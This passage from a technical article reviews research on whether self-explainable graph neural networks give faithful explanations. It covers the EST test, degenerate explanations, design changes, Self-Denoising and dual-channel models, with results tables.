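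$\Phi$ stands for the model's output and $d$ measures how much it changes. The general sufficiency score averages over altered inputs, while EST takes the worst case, so that many harmless deletions don't dilute the effect of one that matters. There are too many graphs $G'$ to try all of them, so the tester samples them.

1. Keep every node and edge of the explanation.
2. Keep each other node with probability 0.5.
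3. Of the remaining edges outside the explanation, keep each with probability 0.5.
4. Run the whole model, selector included, and record how much the output changes.
5. Repeat up to a fixed budget and report the largest change.

AIM samples nodes in the same way, but it deletes no further edges and averages over the samples. If EST could check every $G'$, an explanation would pass only if it guaranteed the label under every deletion, so EST would reject any trivial explanation that isn't also a prime implicant.

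To compare scores, Azzolin and colleagues used models they knew gave degenerate explanations. A score rejects an explanation if any of up to 50 altered graphs changes the prediction or leaves the model highly uncertain. Necessity scores instead reject it if the prediction stays the same. The table gives the percentage of explanations rejected for GSAT, where higher is better. MNISTsp consists of handwritten digits converted to graphs of image patches. SST2P consists of short texts labeled by sentiment, each with exactly one comma and one full stop.

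| Score | RBGV | MNISTsp | MUTAG | SST2P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fidelity-minus | 12 | 65 | 21 | 51 |
| Fidelity-plus | 15 | 38 | 5 | 19 |
| Robust fidelity-minus | 11 | 99 | 70 | 14 |
| Rest swapped with another graph's | 3 | 99 | 99 | 7 |
| EST | 49 | 100 | 94 | 62 |

EST rejected at least 48% of the explanations it should reject on every combination of the four datasets and three models. The swapping test appears to do just as well on MNISTsp and MUTAG, but it also rejects explanations that contain all the relevant information. When the explanations on RBGV consisted of every node of the majority colour, the swapping test rejected at least 76% of them and EST rejected about 1%. This is probably because the part swapped in can contain more blue nodes than the explanation has red ones. The swapping test's rejections are correct under a standard that allows additions to the graph. EST considers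 only deletions, so, like AIM, it can't detect when a prediction depends on a word being absent.

EST still accepts about half of the degenerate explanations on RBGV, and the sampling probably explains much of this. Suppose a graph has 60 red and 40 blue nodes. A random half of them has more blue than red only about 2% of the time, so the chance that 50 samples include such a case is about 59%. With 70 red and 30 blue nodes, that chance is below 0.1%. Taking more samples raised the rejection rate to about 65% for GSAT, while the other scores stayed at 17% or less. Deliberately choosing which nodes to delete would be more efficient, since removing all the red nodes changes the answer at once.

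A rejected explanation isn't necessarily degenerate. The model may have changed its prediction only because the sampled graph was unfamiliar. Azzolin and colleagues accept some false rejections because they consider it worse to approve a misleading explanation.

Explanations that match human expectations still need such a test. In another experiment, the explanations highlighted the digit in an image, as a person would expect, but changing coloured patches outside the explanation cut accuracy from nearly 100% to below 4%. Robust fidelity-minus rejected at most 16% of these explanations on average, and EST rejected about half.

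### Degenerate explanations in ordinary training

Azzolin and colleagues also trained models with their usual losses, and chose settings that favoured small explanations without reducing accuracy much. DIR, which the proof doesn't cover, keeps a fixed share of the graph, set to 10% in these experiments.

| Dataset | Model | Accuracy (%) | Rejected by EST (%) | Typical explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
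| RBGV | GSAT | 100.0 | 59.3 | one red or blue node |
| RBGV | SMGNN | 98.9 | 86.8 | green and violet nodes |
| MNISTsp | GSAT | 94.7 | 2.4 | the digit and some background |
| MNISTsp | SMGNN | 86.8 | 99.5 | background |
| SST2P | GSAT | 84.0 | 0.0 | the whole text |
| SST2P | DIR | 82.5 | 49.5 | punctuation and common words |
| SST2P | SMGNN | 83.0 | 4.3 | emotional words |

The last column describes examples from single training runs, so it is only a rough guide. In one RBGV run, for instance, the model gave green and violet nodes as the explanation for one class and assigned zero relevance to every node for the other.

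The outcome depends on both the model and the dataset. SMGNN highlighted sensible words on SST2P but background patches on MNISTsp, where GSAT highlighted the digit. GSAT's perfect result on SST2P is uninformative because its explanation is the whole text and EST doesn't penalise irrelevant content.

On the molecules in MUTAG, EST rejected 64.5% of GSAT's explanations and 75.2% of SMGNN's. Azzolin and colleagues are more cautious about these results because nobody knows the full rule behind the labels. The explanations tended to highlight single atoms that give little information about the label by themselves.

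### Changing the design

In *Reconsidering Faithfulness in Regular, Self-Explainable, and Domain Invariant GNNs*, Azzolin and colleagues tested four changes meant to stop information outside the explanation from reaching the prediction.

- **Hard scores.** Everything outside the explanation gets a score of exactly zero, so the classifier can't use it at reduced strength.
- **Readout over the explanation.** When the classifier pools the nodes to label the whole graph, it pools only the selected ones, or at least weights nodes by their scores.
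- **Raw features.** The classifier receives the original node features. The selector's internal numbers for a node already contain information from its neighbours.
- **Local aggregation.** Nodes exchange messages only with their neighbours, and not through shortcuts that connect the whole graph.

None of the six models examined had all four in its standard form. The table shows what happened to accuracy and faithfulness (the harmonic mean of sufficiency and necessity), both in percent, on Motif2. RAGE is another self-explainable GNN.

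| Change | GSAT accuracy | GSAT faithfulness | RAGE accuracy | RAGE faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92 | 61 | 83 | 64 |
| Readout | 92 | 63 | 85 | 66 |
| Hard scores | 53 | 24 | 85 | 65 |
| Both | 57 | 37 | 83 | 64 |

Hard scores, in principle the most direct fix, cut GSAT's accuracy from 92% to 53% and its faithfulness by more than half. Its accuracy on the training graphs was only about 50%, so the model failed to learn the task. Azzolin and colleagues attribute this to exact zeros, which gradient descent handles badly. Hard scores did not hurt RAGE on Motif2, and they raised its faithfulness from 33 to 46 on BBBP, a dataset of molecules.

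In a separate experiment on Motif2 graphs with unfamiliar bases, hard scores raised GSAT's accuracy from 75% to 86% but lowered the faithfulness of its explanations from 58 to 42.

Pooling over the explanation was the safest change. On datasets where a small part of the graph plausibly determines the label, it improved faithfulness in 10 of 15 cases and left it unchanged in four. The largest gain in accuracy came from combining changes. Adding the three changes that LECI lacked raised its accuracy on CMNIST, a dataset of coloured digits, from 26% to 75% and its faithfulness from 48 to 61.

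The same changes can make results worse when the label depends on the whole graph. Giving CIGA raw features on LBAPcore, another molecular dataset, reduced its accuracy from 69% to 49% and its faithfulness from 33 to 3. An ordinary GNN that uses the full graph reached 69.7% on this dataset, so selecting part of the graph may offer no advantage there.

Even if all four changes worked perfectly, a selector could still encode the answer. The changes control what the classifier receives, but the selector still uses the whole input to choose what to send. Azzolin and colleagues note that the selector also has to be stable, because a change outside the explanation can lead it to select something else and so alter the prediction. Text researchers have tried training an adversary to predict the label from whatever the selector leaves out, so that the selector has to include all the useful information.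 Azzolin and colleagues doubt that this is enough, since DIR works in a similar way and still gave degenerate explanations.

### Explanations that change when the model is rerun

When a self-explainable GNN is run on its own explanation, it often selects a different part, dropping edges that it selected the first time or adding new ones. If the explanation contained the model's evidence, the model should select the same part again. Tai, Liu and colleagues (2026) investigate this inconsistency in *Why Self-Inconsistency Arises in GNN Explanations and How to Exploit It*. The same group had found it in all the main types of self-explainable GNN in an earlier paper.

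Masking the graph can change the selector's edge scores even though the model's weights stay the same. The immediate cause is message passing. The selector scores an edge using the embeddings of the two nodes it connects, which depend on messages from their neighbours, and masking weakens some of these messages.

Edges in the known correct explanation mostly keep their scores, while the scores of some other edges change. Tai and colleagues suggest that the model learns a definite signal for or against some edges and none for the rest, whose scores depend on their surroundings. Consistent with this, a stronger size penalty on SMGNN made even the important edges' scores more dependent on their surroundings. At the strongest penalty, these scores were at least as sensitive as those of the unimportant edges, and accuracy fell to 81%, from 95–97% with weak penalties.

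Their correction, Self-Denoising, lowers the score of an edge in proportion to how much it changed. If $m_1$ and $m_2$ are its scores in the two runs, the new score is

$$\tilde{m} = \max\big(0,\; (1 - \eta\,|m_1 - m_2|)\, m_1\big)$$

where $\eta$ sets the strength. With $\eta = 1$, an edge that falls from 0.9 to 0.4 ends up at 0.45, below an edge that scored 0.8 both times.

The correction improved agreement with the known explanations in all 16 combinations of four models and four datasets, by up to 3.9 percentage points, and required about 4–6% more computation. Its effect on fidelity-minus was mixed. For a model that uses attention weights as explanations, fidelity-minus improved from 2.06% to 1.24% on the molecular dataset Benzene but worsened from 0.37% to 1.22% on Mutagenicity. Tai and colleagues suspect that the corrected masks differ from those the classifier was trained on.

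A stable explanation can still be degenerate. In the word example, a model that runs on "of" alone selects "of" again, so its explanation is consistent but doesn't show the reason for the prediction. Running the model on "the" alone would reveal the code, because the selector would try to select "of" instead. A consistency check therefore detects this code for only one of the two classes.

The size penalty is also hard to set. Tai and colleagues cite earlier findings that a weak penalty leaves redundant edges in the explanation, while a very strong one leads to degenerate explanations.

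### Adding a channel for rules

Some of these failures occur because the explanation has to be a subgraph, but the model's rule doesn't depend on a particular subgraph. For example, no small set of nodes can express the rule "more blue nodes than red". Azzolin and colleagues therefore propose dual-channel GNNs, which combine a self-explainable GNN with a simple model that a person can read. In their experiments, the second channel applies a linear model to the summed features of all the nodes. A small network learns to combine the two channels, and training pushes it to ignore an unnecessary channel.

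They tested the idea on three synthetic tasks. In one, the model must decide whether red or blue nodes are more common, and in another, whether a graph contains both a cycle and at least two red nodes. In the third, the label depends only on an attached motif. The table gives the accuracy, in percent, of the GSAT-based version before and after one channel is set to zero.

| Task | Both channels | Without the GNN | Without the rule |
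|---|---|---|---|
| Red or blue majority | 100 | 100 | 50 |
| Cycle and two red nodes | 100 | 50 | 60 |
| Motif | 93 | 34 | 93 |

The model used the appropriate channel for each task. In the majority task, the linear weights showed the correct rule, which compares the two counts. In the task with cycles, the linear channel detected the red nodes, so the GNN only had to detect the cycle, which also made its explanations more compact.

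On five real datasets, the dual-channel models' accuracy was within two percentage points of the originals'. The results on unfamiliar graphs varied more. With SMGNN as the base, accuracy on one version of the cycle task rose from 55% to 93%, but on one version of the motif task it fell from 62% to 43%.

The second channel is readable only if the features are readable. Word counts would be, but the sentiment dataset describes each word with numbers from inside a language model, so a weight on one of those numbers means little to a person. The GNN channel also trains with the same kind of loss as before, so it could still encode its answer in what it selects.

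For word features, though, a linear channel can show the effect of words that are absent from a paper, which no selection of the words present can do. In the three-node example, it could give "gene" a negative weight, and a user would see that the word counts against "machine learning" even when none of the papers contains it.
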